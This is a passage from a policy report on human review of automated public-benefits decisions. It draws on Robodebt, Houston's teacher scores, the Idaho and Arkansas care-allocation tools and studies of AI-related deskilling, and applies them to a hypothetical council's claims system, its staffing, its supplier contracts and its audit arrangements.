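Australia's government deliberately removed human checks from its Robodebt debt-recovery scheme to handle more cases. According to Services Australia, the agency that pays benefits, Robodebt began as a pilot in early 2015 and ran in several versions until late 2019. It compared the income that people on benefits had declared with tax records, and raised debts where the two differed. The calculation was simple arithmetic and involved no AI.

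The government had compared these records for years before Robodebt. According to an extract from the Royal Commission's report reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year by hand. They chose the files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment, and a compliance officer searched each one for relevant information. In its response to the report, the Australian Government cites evidence to the Commission of 681,292 reviews under one later version of the scheme, which began in early 2017. The scheme ended in late 2019, so that is more than 227,000 reviews a year, over 11 times the earlier number.

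To increase the volume this much, the government needed either many more officers or much less work on each file, and it chose less work. In a passage of its report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, the Commission calls the plan to "reduce (and preferably obviate) human involvement" critical to achieving the predicted savings.

Tax records often show what a person earned over a long period, while benefits depend on income in each fortnight. Before Robodebt, officers sometimes made a crude estimate by spreading the total evenly across the fortnights, but only in limited circumstances and often after the person agreed that the result matched their actual income. Robodebt spread the total automatically unless the person supplied other information that the department accepted.

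Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. If the employer reported the money as a full year's pay, Australia's Robodebt scheme would treat the student as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 fortnights on benefits. A caseworker could correct the record in a few minutes by phoning the student or the employer.

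The news agency AAP reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, roughly A$2,000 each, and that a settlement came to A$1.2 billion. After the Commission reported, the government services minister said the government had created thousands of permanent posts, according to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023).

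Restoring human officers to the Robodebt scheme would have helped only if they were free to use a method other than averaging people's pay, or if a lawyer had stopped the averaging. The Australian financial regulator APRA (2024) notes in its summary that the Commission found the scheme did not comply with the law on calculating income. An officer ordered to average everybody's pay would have reached the same unlawful result even with an hour for each file. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* took the report's key message to be that there "should have been a human in the loop", which is therefore only partly right.

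The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that proposals for new spending or savings state whether they need a change in the law and include any legal advice on this. It also recommended that officials document the assumptions behind the expected savings from compliance measures, so that the finance department can test them. Mrs Hale's council could do the same in its business case, where the assumption that three or four minutes are enough most needs testing.

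### Who needs to know what

The budget treats all staff hours as interchangeable, but a statistician could not have applied the arrears rule, and a caseworker could not have found out why the summary left out the letter. Review needs at least five kinds of expertise, and agencies can share some of them.

| Expertise | What it adds in a case like Mrs Hale's | Can agencies share it? |
|---|---|---|
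| Caseworkers who know the law and the facts | They read the letter and apply the arrears rule | Only where they apply the same rules |
| Statisticians | They find that wrong refusals are concentrated among people with irregular pay | Yes, with access to each agency's data |
| Engineers | They trace why the system ignored the letter | Yes, especially for agencies that use the same product |
| Lawyers | They confirm that the method of calculating income is lawful | Largely, where national rules apply |
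| Managers able to suspend use | They stop the summaries and move staff to manual work | No |

Few councils need a full-time statistician for one system. If ten councils each need 140 hours of a statistician's time a year, they can employ one person between them. A shared team also reviews the same product in several councils, so if it finds missing letters in one, it can warn the others. The Royal Commission recommended a similar national body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions for technical faults, fairness and bias.

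However, all ten councils would share the team's blind spots, and its members would rarely meet a claimant. The team would therefore need regular reports from caseworkers, who are usually the first to notice problems. The Commission recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, and wanted senior managers at Services Australia to spend some time in frontline jobs.

A manager's power to suspend is hard to share because a shared team could recommend a suspension but wouldn't control the staff or budget the council would need to prepare claims by hand.

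Software can do some of the checking, which would save staff time. A second AI model is a cheap way to check the first, but Ghanem, writing about software security, warns that models built from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Ghanem cites research by Goel and colleagues that found models' errors became more correlated as the models became more capable. Tools that follow fixed rules avoid this problem for the kinds of fault they cover. A short program could compare the files Mrs Hale uploaded with those used in the summary, and flag the employer's letter. A caseworker would still have to decide whether the letter mattered, but would not have to search for it.

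### Does skill fade?

The budget also assumes that reviewers stay as good at deciding claims as they were before they had the system. They may get worse if they stop deciding claims unaided.

The best-known recent evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it on some days and not on others.

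Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. This differs from a reviewer's detection rate, because nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 examinations after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers suggest that doctors who grow used to AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it, but did not measure any of these.

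The study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could also explain the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for both. But Poland also suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first.

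In the second period, doctors who used the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the earlier 28.4%. This makes a change in the patients more plausible, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues infer that trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already deteriorated. Alternatively, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after).

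Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they look for growths. If they worked faster in the busier second period, they could have found fewer growths without losing any skill.

A newer and larger study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

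| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI, but Pedersen and colleagues found no evidence that they kept the improvement afterwards. Three of these seven doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The less experienced doctors also had about 17 months of extra practice between the first phase and the last, which might have hidden a loss of skill.

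Both studies may be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once the AI is gone. Benefits reviewers are more like the Polish doctors, because they use the system every day and have to manage without it when it fails or omits something. If the loss is temporary, a council that suspends its system should expect reviewers to make more mistakes at first and then recover.

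There is much less evidence from public offices. Nobody seems to have compared officials' unaided decisions before and after they started using an AI system. The child welfare workers in Allegheny County had learned the job before they had the tool, so their results don't show how long such skill lasts. Even in medicine, the review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. A council therefore has good reason to test its own reviewers but no reliable figure for how fast they will lose skill.

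### Unaided practice and new staff

Whether reviewers keep their skill probably depends on how they check claims. Reviewers who read the file and record a provisional judgement before seeing the recommendation practise the whole job on every claim, while those who approve summaries in three minutes practise only reading summaries.

Under the selective plan, five in six of the claims reviewers see would be recommended refusals, so they might forget what an ordinary valid claim looks like and start to expect something wrong in every file. The council could correct this by giving each reviewer some claims, including straightforward ones, to decide without any AI output. If reviewers decide 1,200 claims a year this way and each takes 30 minutes instead of 20, this adds 200 hours of work, about a seventh of one post. The council could also run the system on these claims without showing anyone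 the results, and compare its recommendations with the reviewers' decisions.

New staff have a harder problem because they have no earlier skill to preserve. Trainees usually learn on simple claims, so if an office automates those, trainees have to start with difficult ones. They may also appear more capable than they are. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while the AI was on, and a supervisor who saw only those results could have thought the doctors themselves had improved.

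Trainees at the council could therefore decide claims unaided, under supervision, for their first three months, and pass a test before they see any recommendations. If two people join each year and each needs 150 hours of a colleague's time, supervision takes 300 hours. Adding the 200 hours of unaided practice brings the total to 500 of the 590 training hours in the selective plan. That leaves about ten hours a year per person for all other training, which is tight in a year when the benefit rules change.

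The Royal Commission also asked the Australian government to explore setting up a college inside Services Australia to teach staff the skills and knowledge their jobs require. Small councils can't run their own college, but they could share a course with other councils that apply the same rules.

### When a public body cannot afford review

If the council has money for only four reviewers, they will have 5,600 hours a year between them. That is enough for 16,800 full checks if they do nothing else, which is fewer than the 20,000 recommended refusals. Shortening each check to 14 minutes would make the selective plan's first checks fit within those hours, but nobody would know whether 14 minutes was enough to find a missing letter.

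The council could measure how long review takes with an exercise that Bossola proposes. It would give an AI output with a plausible omission to whoever covers for the usual reviewer, and time that person's investigation using the records they would have in practice. Testing the stand-in is sensible because a team of four loses a quarter of its capacity whenever one member is away. If the check takes more time than the team has, Bossola advises narrowing what the system does until the team can supervise it.

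*Narrower use* could mean the system handles only claims from people with one employer and regular pay. It could also mean the system stops drafting refusals and only adds up payslips, linking each figure to its document so that a reviewer can check it faster. Either way, the council has to keep enough caseworkers for the rest of the work, which reduces the saving.

*Lower volume* suits services that choose how many cases to open. A fraud team or an inspectorate can limit its inquiries to the number its staff can investigate properly. The Dutch benefits service, for example, examined only as many high-scoring files as it had capacity for. A benefits office can't turn applicants away, so if it uses the system for fewer claims, officials have to decide the rest unaided, at 30 minutes each.

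*Shared reviewers* make absences easier to cover, since a pool of 20 loses only 5% of its capacity when one person is ill. Councils that share reviewers have to apply the same rules, and each has to give the reviewers the legal power to decide its claims. The pool helps less if all the councils are busy at once, for example after a large local employer closes.

The remaining choice is *no deployment*, and its cost depends on what the public body does now. According to the budget figures, the council already employs about 40 people to decide claims, so it can afford nine reviewers unless it has promised the savings elsewhere. It should keep those posts until it has measured how long checking takes. A body that wants to start something new, such as scoring every claimant for fraud, has no such staff to redeploy. If it can't pay people to check the scores, it should probably not use them, since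 it would lose only a predicted saving and would avoid accusing people based on unchecked scores.

Doing without a system can also hurt people. If the council had 30 staff for work that takes 40, it would fall behind by roughly 25,000 claims a year, and people like Mrs Hale would wait months for help with their rent. With the system, the same 30 staff could fully check every recommendation and keep up with the claims.

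## What must a public body be able to check and change in a supplier's system?

With half an hour and the full file, Mrs Hale's reviewer could have found the employer's letter and corrected her income. But he would not have known why the summary left the letter out, whether a recent update had caused the fault, or how many other claimants it affected. To find out, the council needs the system's logs and test data, and details of the version and settings in use. If the supplier controls all of these, even an excellent caseworker can correct only the errors that can be found by reading individual files.

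### The scores that Houston could not check

From 2011 to 2015, Houston's school district rated many teachers with a statistical model owned by the software company SAS. The model compared the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. A result below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five categories. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas, the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

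SAS treated its code as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not audit the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert, who had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, could not reproduce the scores. A supervisor who knew a teacher's work well might have disagreed with a score, but could not have shown that SAS had miscalculated it. Correcting a known mistake was also difficult, because the district would have had to pay SAS to analyse every teacher again, which could have changed everyone else's scores.

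Supervisors also watched lessons and rated them, which could have provided independent evidence. The teachers alleged that the district made supervisors align their ratings with the SAS scores. The district denied this, and the judge found that the evidence conflicted. If the allegation was true, a supervisor who had seen a teacher teach well could still have given her a low rating to match an incorrectly low score.

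Other faults, like the pattern in the Dutch risk scores, would have shown up only in a comparison of many cases. Education Week (2017) reports that the method put teachers of high-achieving students and of students learning English at risk of lower scores.

The judge allowed the teachers' claim of unfair procedure to continue because they could not check their scores. He relied on an earlier case in which air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests and could not have the samples retested because they no longer existed. He did not order SAS to reveal its code. He wrote that if a public body uses secret algorithms for such serious decisions and cannot give people a fair way to contest them, the remedy is to end the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. He rejected the claim that the scores were irrational, because the constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools", and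 he did not decide whether the model measured good teaching.

The two sides then settled. The American Federation of Teachers, a union, said the settlement ended the use of such scores to dismiss Houston teachers, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Access from purchase to appeal

The council should test a system on its own closed claims before buying it. A supplier's accuracy figure depends on which files the supplier tested. If 2% of claims include a letter about arrears, a random test of 500 files will contain about ten such claims, and a system that ignored those letters could still get 98% of the files right. The council should therefore choose the test files itself, include plenty with unusual documents, and keep them from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the system to pass.

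Once the system is in use, the council needs a log for each claim that records which documents the system opened, which version and settings it used, and what it produced. An engineer could then search for every claim where the system skipped an uploaded file. The settings matter because a technical change can remove most cases from human review while the written rule stays the same, as Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions showed. The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs only if the logs are under their control, so the contract has to give the council control of them.

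An update can change who receives a wrong recommendation without changing the system's overall accuracy. Suppose the old and new versions each get 50 of the same 1,000 test claims wrong, but only 20 of those claims are the same. Both versions are 95% accurate, yet the new one gets 30 claims wrong that the old one got right. Reviewers who had learned where the old version went wrong might miss these new errors. To find them, the council needs to run both versions on the same files before the update goes live.

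When a decision is disputed, the council has to establish what the system did when the decision was made. If the council ran Mrs Hale's claim through the current version, the new summary might include the letter, but this would not show what her reviewer had read. The council needs the original output, and the version and settings that produced it.

Checking a system's past decisions can require access to its earlier versions, as an early case in Idaho shows. The state's health department used its own software to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and people whose budgets fell went to court. In March 2012 both sides agreed to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction*, which restored the plaintiffs' services and required the department to give participants, on request, the unredacted spreadsheet used to calculate their budgets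 and its earlier versions. The order lists seven versions from November 2007 to May 2011, two of them dated four days apart. A participant given the wrong version could have followed every step of the calculation and still been unable to explain their budget.

### Six kinds of control

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) divides control over an AI-supported decision into six elements. Wei and Shu wrote it after a public dispute between the US Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic over limits on military uses of Anthropic's models. The examples in the last column apply the six elements to Mrs Hale's council.

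| Element | What the institution controls | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | A fraud score may prompt a check but may not freeze a claim |
| Routing | How work passes between models, fallbacks and reviewers | Every recommended refusal goes to a reviewer |
| Version | When to replace, upgrade or roll back a model | A new summary model waits until the council has tested it |
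| Constraint | What the system refuses to do, and when it must refer a case upwards | A content filter may not block a medical letter that mentions self-harm |
| Audit | Logs, the origin of data, and records for later review | The council can see which documents the system opened |
| Action | Final approval | An official decides whether to refuse the claim |

Routing and version control carry over to civilian administration almost unchanged. Policy does too, although a council must work within rules that a legislature or ministry has set.

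Wei and Shu's concern that a supplier's restrictions could limit what a state can do applies only partly to a council. A council needs to be able to remove a filter that hides relevant evidence. But if a supplier refused to use nationality in a fraud score, the refusal would protect claimants, and the council should have no power to override it. The law should bar the council from using nationality this way even if the supplier would allow it.

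Audit records have to be available to more people than in the military version, where mainly the operator needs them. Benefits claimants and tribunals need them too. If SAS had shown its code to Houston's managers in confidence, they could have checked the scores, but a teacher facing dismissal might still have had nothing to examine.

Final approval adds the least, since Mrs Hale's council had it throughout.

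Wei and Shu also describe how suppliers can gain influence without intending to. A supplier that could withdraw its service has more bargaining power even if it never does so. Staff may also adapt to what the product does well. For example, a council whose system reads payslips accurately but letters badly might gradually stop asking claimants for letters.

Wei and Shu propose putting suppliers' models underneath a layer of state-owned software that handles routing, limits, logs and approvals. The council could then replace the model that writes summaries without rebuilding its review procedure. This seems sensible, but the paper is a conceptual argument and does not evaluate such a system in use. Wei and Shu also keep the inner workings of their design secret, so outsiders can't test whether it would provide the control they describe. And none of the six elements requires anyone to check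 whether the recommendations are right, so a council could have all six and still refuse people like Mrs Hale for years.

### An order to correct, and something to change to

Two concepts from Tran's review come closer to dealing with errors. *Authoritative corrigibility* means that well-supported evidence of a problem can reach a body with the power to correct it. People need a way to record the evidence and send it to that body, which must give a reasoned answer that others can review. It must also be able to carry out any change. The body may decide to keep the system, as long as it documents why and can revise the decision later.

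*Retained option value* means that an institution still has a workable alternative after committing to a system. The alternative could be another supplier, a modified system, or a return to a simpler process. The institution must be able to adopt it with the time and money available, and without interrupting the service.

Tran uses two invented hospitals to show why an institution needs both a practical way to stop using a system and a duty to consider evidence that it should. In one, an oversight committee can suspend a system, but the hospital has no safe way to run the service without it. In the other, the hospital could switch systems easily, but nobody has to consider evidence that it should.

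Arkansas had a problem like the first hospital's. In 2016 the state began using an algorithm instead of nurses to decide how many hours of home care disabled people received. People who sued said their hours fell by 43% on average, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of a state Supreme Court ruling. The court upheld a temporary order in their favour. In a separate case, a federal judge ruled that the state had not given people adequate notice of how it was changing the calculation, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). In May 2018 a state judge banned the algorithm until the Department of Human Services had properly adopted rules for it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. About 8,000 people received care under the programme.

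After a court ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm, the state had no authorised way to allocate care, even by letting nurses decide again. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* page explains that the federal government had approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *DHS told to apply disabled care tool* that a federal official told the state it could not use nurses' discretion and that the government had approved no other method.

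The department adopted an emergency rule, and the state's Supreme Court later overturned an order holding the department in contempt. In a dissent quoted by the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, Chief Justice Kemp pointed out that the department had not shown that it asked the federal government about another method. So an alternative may have been possible if the state had looked for one before it switched. The ban would not have guaranteed accurate allocations, because a state can give proper notice of a bad formula and then use it.

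### What to put in the contract

Mrs Hale's council could turn Tran's two concepts into contract terms. The periods in this table are illustrative.

| Term | What the contract would provide | How the council would know it works |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | The council, or a tester it chooses, may run its own files through the system at any time and publish the results | It has results from a test that the supplier did not design or run |
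| Notice of changes | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of changes to the model, instructions or thresholds, and provides the new version for testing | It has compared both versions on the same files |
| Rollback | The supplier keeps the previous version for six months and restores it within one working day | It has timed a restoration |
| Data export | The council can take out its claims and logs in a format that other software can read | Other software has opened a complete export |
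| Manual fallback | The supplier hands over unfinished claims in a form that staff can use | Staff have decided a week's claims without the system |

Authoritative corrigibility depends on evidence from testing and notice. The contract should also require the supplier to investigate reported faults and answer by a fixed date. But the contract can't make the council act on the answer, so the council's own rules should require the manager who can suspend the system to respond to test results.

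Rollback, export and fallback keep a public body's alternatives open. Tran considers a tested export or migration stronger evidence than a contractual right to terminate, because leaving a supplier may involve rewriting connected software, moving large amounts of data and retraining staff. A council that discovers this only when it wants to leave may be unable to use its right to terminate.

The manual fallback is probably the hardest to keep. With 100,000 claims a year, the council receives about 8,300 a month. The nine staff in the selective review plan could decide only about 2,100 at 30 minutes each, even if they did nothing else, so about 6,200 claimants would be waiting after one month. The council would need a budget for interim payments and an agreement to borrow staff. Rolling back to an earlier version is much cheaper if an update caused the fault, but it won't help if the supplier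 withdraws the product or every version has the same fault.

Suppliers may reasonably object that testing and disclosure would expose their trade secrets, but much of the access described here does not require the source code. The council can learn how often the system misses letters by giving it files and examining the output. Houston's experience also suggests that code alone may not be enough, since the teachers' expert had some access to it and still could not reproduce the scores. If a claimant needs confidential material, a court or tribunal can limit who sees it and which parts they see.

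Before buying a system, a public body should settle what it will be able to check and change. Idaho considered an assessment tool whose publisher did not let benefit recipients see the manual. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group that represented the recipients, reports that a judge told the state to allow the manual's release or choose another method. A small council may not be able to persuade a large supplier to accept terms that allow these checks and changes, but councils that buy together have a better chance.

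### Would a locally run system be easier to check?

A public body could avoid some of these negotiations by running its own system. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that runs on local machines and compared it with the chatbot that a large technology company provides for Portugal's government website. Both use the website's pages to answer questions about more than 2,300 public services.

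The researchers asked each chatbot 146 questions in short and long forms, and scored the answers from 0 to 5 for how closely they matched reference answers. The local chatbot averaged 4.14 on short questions and 3.97 on long ones, and the bought chatbot averaged 4.02 and 4.01. The local chatbot declined 98% of a separate set of inappropriate questions, and the bought one declined 100%.

These scores suggest that a public body doesn't need a large commercial provider to answer questions of this kind. But an AI model gave the scores, and the local chatbot ran on a version of that same model with further training in Portuguese. The scorer may therefore have given higher scores to answers worded in its own style, and the differences are small enough for this to matter. "Affordable" is also hard to assess, because the paper gives no cost. Its speed tests used a machine with ten graphics processors,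 and the slowest 5% of short replies took about 30 seconds or more when 100 people used the chatbot at once.

The chatbots also did a much easier task than the council's system, because they explain how to apply for housing and do not recommend who should get it. We cannot tell from this trial whether a local model would summarise Mrs Hale's documents more reliably than one bought from a supplier.

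The trial does show one advantage of local control, which is that it can make the causes of mistakes easier to find. The local chatbot scored zero on 6% of the questions it should have been able to answer, and the researchers could trace this to a step that wrongly classified those questions as outside its subject. They had to type every question into the bought chatbot by hand and had only a brief description of how it worked, so they could measure its mistakes but not trace their causes in the same way.

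Idaho's health department had this advantage but didn't use it. According to the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016), the department started building its budget tool with 3,512 records, but so many contained errors or gaps that the software could use only 733. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. The department knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but had not done so. It had also never checked how many people received too little, although its own staff estimated that the tool set inadequate budgets for up to 10 or 15% of participants.

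Staff had once reviewed some of the tool's figures, and 62% of those budgets rose. These cases, like the Dutch objections, may not have been typical, but the result was still a strong reason to test the tool. Instead, the department abolished the review. A manager testified that the department had always intended to test regularly, and that its lawyers advised it to stop while the lawsuit continued. Like Tran's second hospital, the department could have changed its system, but nothing effectively required it to respond to the evidence.

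Ownership did not make the system open either. The ACLU says in its account of the case, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, that the department at first called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets". The tool also relied on scores from an assessment booklet owned by a publisher. The department would not let people use the booklet as evidence at appeal hearings, although a difference of a few points in the score could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

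The court held that the tool was unreliable enough to deprive people of their benefits arbitrarily. It ordered the department to work with the participants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly. The department also had to write down the standard for a higher budget, let people use the relevant parts of the booklet in appeals, and make sure everyone had a suitable person to help them. A settlement later in 2016 gave participants copies of their assessment, including the scoring book, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*. But according to the ACLU's account, last updated in November 2025, Idaho has still not introduced a fair replacement, and the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

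Running a system locally may not remove dependence on suppliers. *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (Belli, 2026) gives the example of "sovereign" local cloud services that rely on foreign providers. Belli also warns that a country using open technology can remain dependent if it has nobody who can audit or modify that technology. Tran notes that a domestic supplier is not necessarily easier to leave than a foreign one.

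Mrs Hale's council should therefore run its own system only if it can also pay people to test and repair it. If the council built one, it would take on the provider's legal duties as well as its own. If it can pay for a few days of a shared statistician's time but not for engineers, it would probably do better to buy a system under a contract that lets the statistician test it.

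## Should a human still decide when the AI makes fewer errors?

Suppose the supplier fixes the summaries, and audits find that the council's system now gets only 1% of claims wrong. Reviewers who catch 60% of wrong recommendations and reject 5% of correct ones would then add more errors than they remove. In 1,000 claims, they would correct six errors and add about 50. Their checks reduce errors only when the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time, so the council could improve its decisions by removing the reviewers.

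### The case against checking every claim

Training would help, but reviewers would have to keep improving as the system did. If the system is wrong 10% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, review does more harm than good once they wrongly reject more than 6.7% of its correct recommendations. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time and they still catch 60% of its errors, that limit falls to 0.6%. Even for a reviewer who caught every error, it would be only about 1%. A second official could prevent many of the mistaken rejections, but that takes more staff time.

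Green points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, and then ask the same staff to judge the predictions, which is harder than making them.

Human review makes applicants wait longer. If it adds two weeks to each of 100,000 claims a year, applicants wait a combined 200,000 extra weeks so that reviewers can catch 600 of the 1,000 errors. That is about 333 weeks of waiting for each error caught, and some people with valid claims will fall behind on their rent while they wait.

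This all depends on the 1% figure, and an agency can be very wrong about its system's error rate. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find fraud. It flagged people and sent questionnaires to mailboxes they often did not monitor. If they didn't reply, it charged them with fraud and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong. That is still terrible, and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways. But the example shows why an agency needs an independent audit before it removes reviewers because of an accuracy figure. For a discretionary hardship payment, there may be no correct answer to audit against.

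The AI's measured error rate also has to remain accurate after testing. If legislators change the arrears rule in April, a system that passed its test in March may go on applying the old rule. Monthly audits would reveal the fault, but only after weeks of wrong refusals.

An average error rate also doesn't show where the errors fall. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 claims include a letter about arrears, and the system gets half of those wrong and everything else right. Its error rate is only 1%, but somebody like Mrs Hale has an even chance of a wrong decision. If the same reviewers check all 1,000 claims, the number of wrong decisions rises from ten to about 54, but if they check only the 20 with letters, it falls to between four and five. The case against checking every claim is therefore strong, but the case against checking the claims where errors cluster is much weaker. The council still needs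 audits to find out which claims those are.

### Grounds other than accuracy

One reason Mrs Hale might want a person to decide her claim, even if the system were more accurate, is that somebody should have to answer for the decision. But the head of the service can answer for it without anyone reviewing each claim, and having a reviewer can make it easier for senior people to avoid responsibility. Green describes how police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Political and managerial control is probably a better way to hold people accountable than a reviewer's signature on each file.

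A claimant also needs reasons. When a decision follows a fixed rule, software can show the calculation and link each figure to a document, and a person can explain it on request. The reason for a discretionary decision is a person's judgement, so a person must actually have made one. Crootof and colleagues warn that a human who does not understand the basis of a recommendation can offer little more than a rationalisation after the event. They cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people considered legal decisions less legitimate as AI became more involved, though it mattered far more whether the data had been collected for that decision. A reviewer who only appears to decide might raise *perceived* legitimacy without giving the claimant a better reason.

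Unusual circumstances are harder to take into account after a decision has been made. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a medical system that estimates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can see that the estimate does not apply. A tribunal can consider such circumstances in a benefits claim, but only if the claimant appeals a refusal, and an audit covers only a sample of claims. This is a good reason to have a person review a claim before a refusal goes out, and to let claimants ask for that review earlier, but it is not a good reason to check simple grants.

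The last reason for a human to decide is that public power should stay with the people the law gives it to. For a fixed calculation, a legislature can meet this requirement by authorising the software and its rules in advance. But if a statute requires an official to weigh hardship, the official has to do so until the legislature changes the statute.

Some people go further and argue that it is disrespectful in itself for a machine to make a decision about a person's life. Crootof and colleagues distinguish a strong form of this argument, in which a human's presence is what matters, from a weaker one, in which the human matters because they listen, consider context or allow a challenge. Only the strong form requires a human in every case, however good the system becomes. Zarsky, a legal scholar they quote, calls such views "neo-Luddite". The strong form is somewhat persuasive when the state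 refuses someone a home or takes away a child. But it would be odd to say that an official Mrs Hale never saw showed her respect by spending four minutes on her case, or that a tenant suffered an indignity by getting the right award from a machine the same day.

### When a reviewer makes a bad system acceptable

Green's larger objection is that rules requiring human oversight can help governments adopt systems they should have rejected. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight, including laws and guidance documents, and argues that they give false comfort because the reviewers they rely on often cannot correct the system. The policies also, he says, let an agency praise an algorithm as better than its staff, then tell critics that staff check it. Austria's employment service, for example, called its algorithm for jobseekers objective and precise, but also described it as merely a "second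 opinion".

Green's main legal example is *State v. Loomis*. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk, at sentencing. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required warnings about the tool and insisted that judges keep their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green considers this reasoning circular, because there is no reason to use the score unless it may change some sentences, in which case the court's worries remain.

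That dilemma is slightly too simple, because a score could inform a decision without determining it, as a witness statement does. Green's stronger argument is that people struggle to limit the weight they give a score. In simulated sentencing decisions, risk assessments led judges, law students and lay people to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations.

Green proposes *institutional oversight*, which has two stages. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing both the algorithm and the human oversight, with evidence that the oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions. If the algorithm violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy, the agency could not use it even with a human reviewer. In the second stage, the agency would publish the justification, and could use the algorithm only after public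 review and approval.

Mrs Hale's council would have struggled at the first stage because it had no evidence that reviewers could find an omission in four minutes. A better-organised council could get some evidence from seeded errors. The results from Allegheny and Colorado suggest that some agencies could pass, so Green's proposal doesn't amount to a ban, even though he is pessimistic about reviewers.

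Public approval is less dependable because benefits claimants are a minority, and voters might accept a harsh system they never expect to face. Claimants would still need legal rights that a vote could not remove. Approval also covers only the version people examined, so the agency would need to seek it again after a major update.

### What is the person there to do?

Crootof and colleagues criticize lawmakers for adding a human without deciding what the human is for, though they take no side on whether to delegate a decision to a machine. They call one version of this mistake the *MABA-MABA trap*, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A lawmaker notices that an algorithm handles context badly and people handle it well, and assumes that combining them will give the best of both. The combination may instead be slow and inconsistent, with a human who has too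 little time to consider context.

They identify nine roles that a human might fill. The examples and tests below apply these roles to Mrs Hale's council.

| Role | Example in a benefits office | A test of whether the person fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Finds the missing letter | Seeded errors |
| Resilience | Prepares claims when the software fails | A week's work without the system |
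| Justificatory | Gives the real reason for a refusal | Explaining a decision from the documents alone |
| Dignitary | Hears the claimant's account | Claimants can speak to the person before a refusal |
| Accountability | Takes responsibility for the decision | The person has the time and power to change it |
| Stand-in | Shows that a check took place | The check could have changed the result |
| Friction | Slows a batch of debt notices | The person can stop the batch before it goes out |
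| "Warm body" | Keeps a job that automation would remove | The post still exists |
| Interface | Helps claimants use the system | People without internet access can apply |

Better AI weakens the case for the human's corrective role much more than the case for the other roles. It may strengthen the case for the resilience role, because staff who rarely see a failure are less prepared to handle one.

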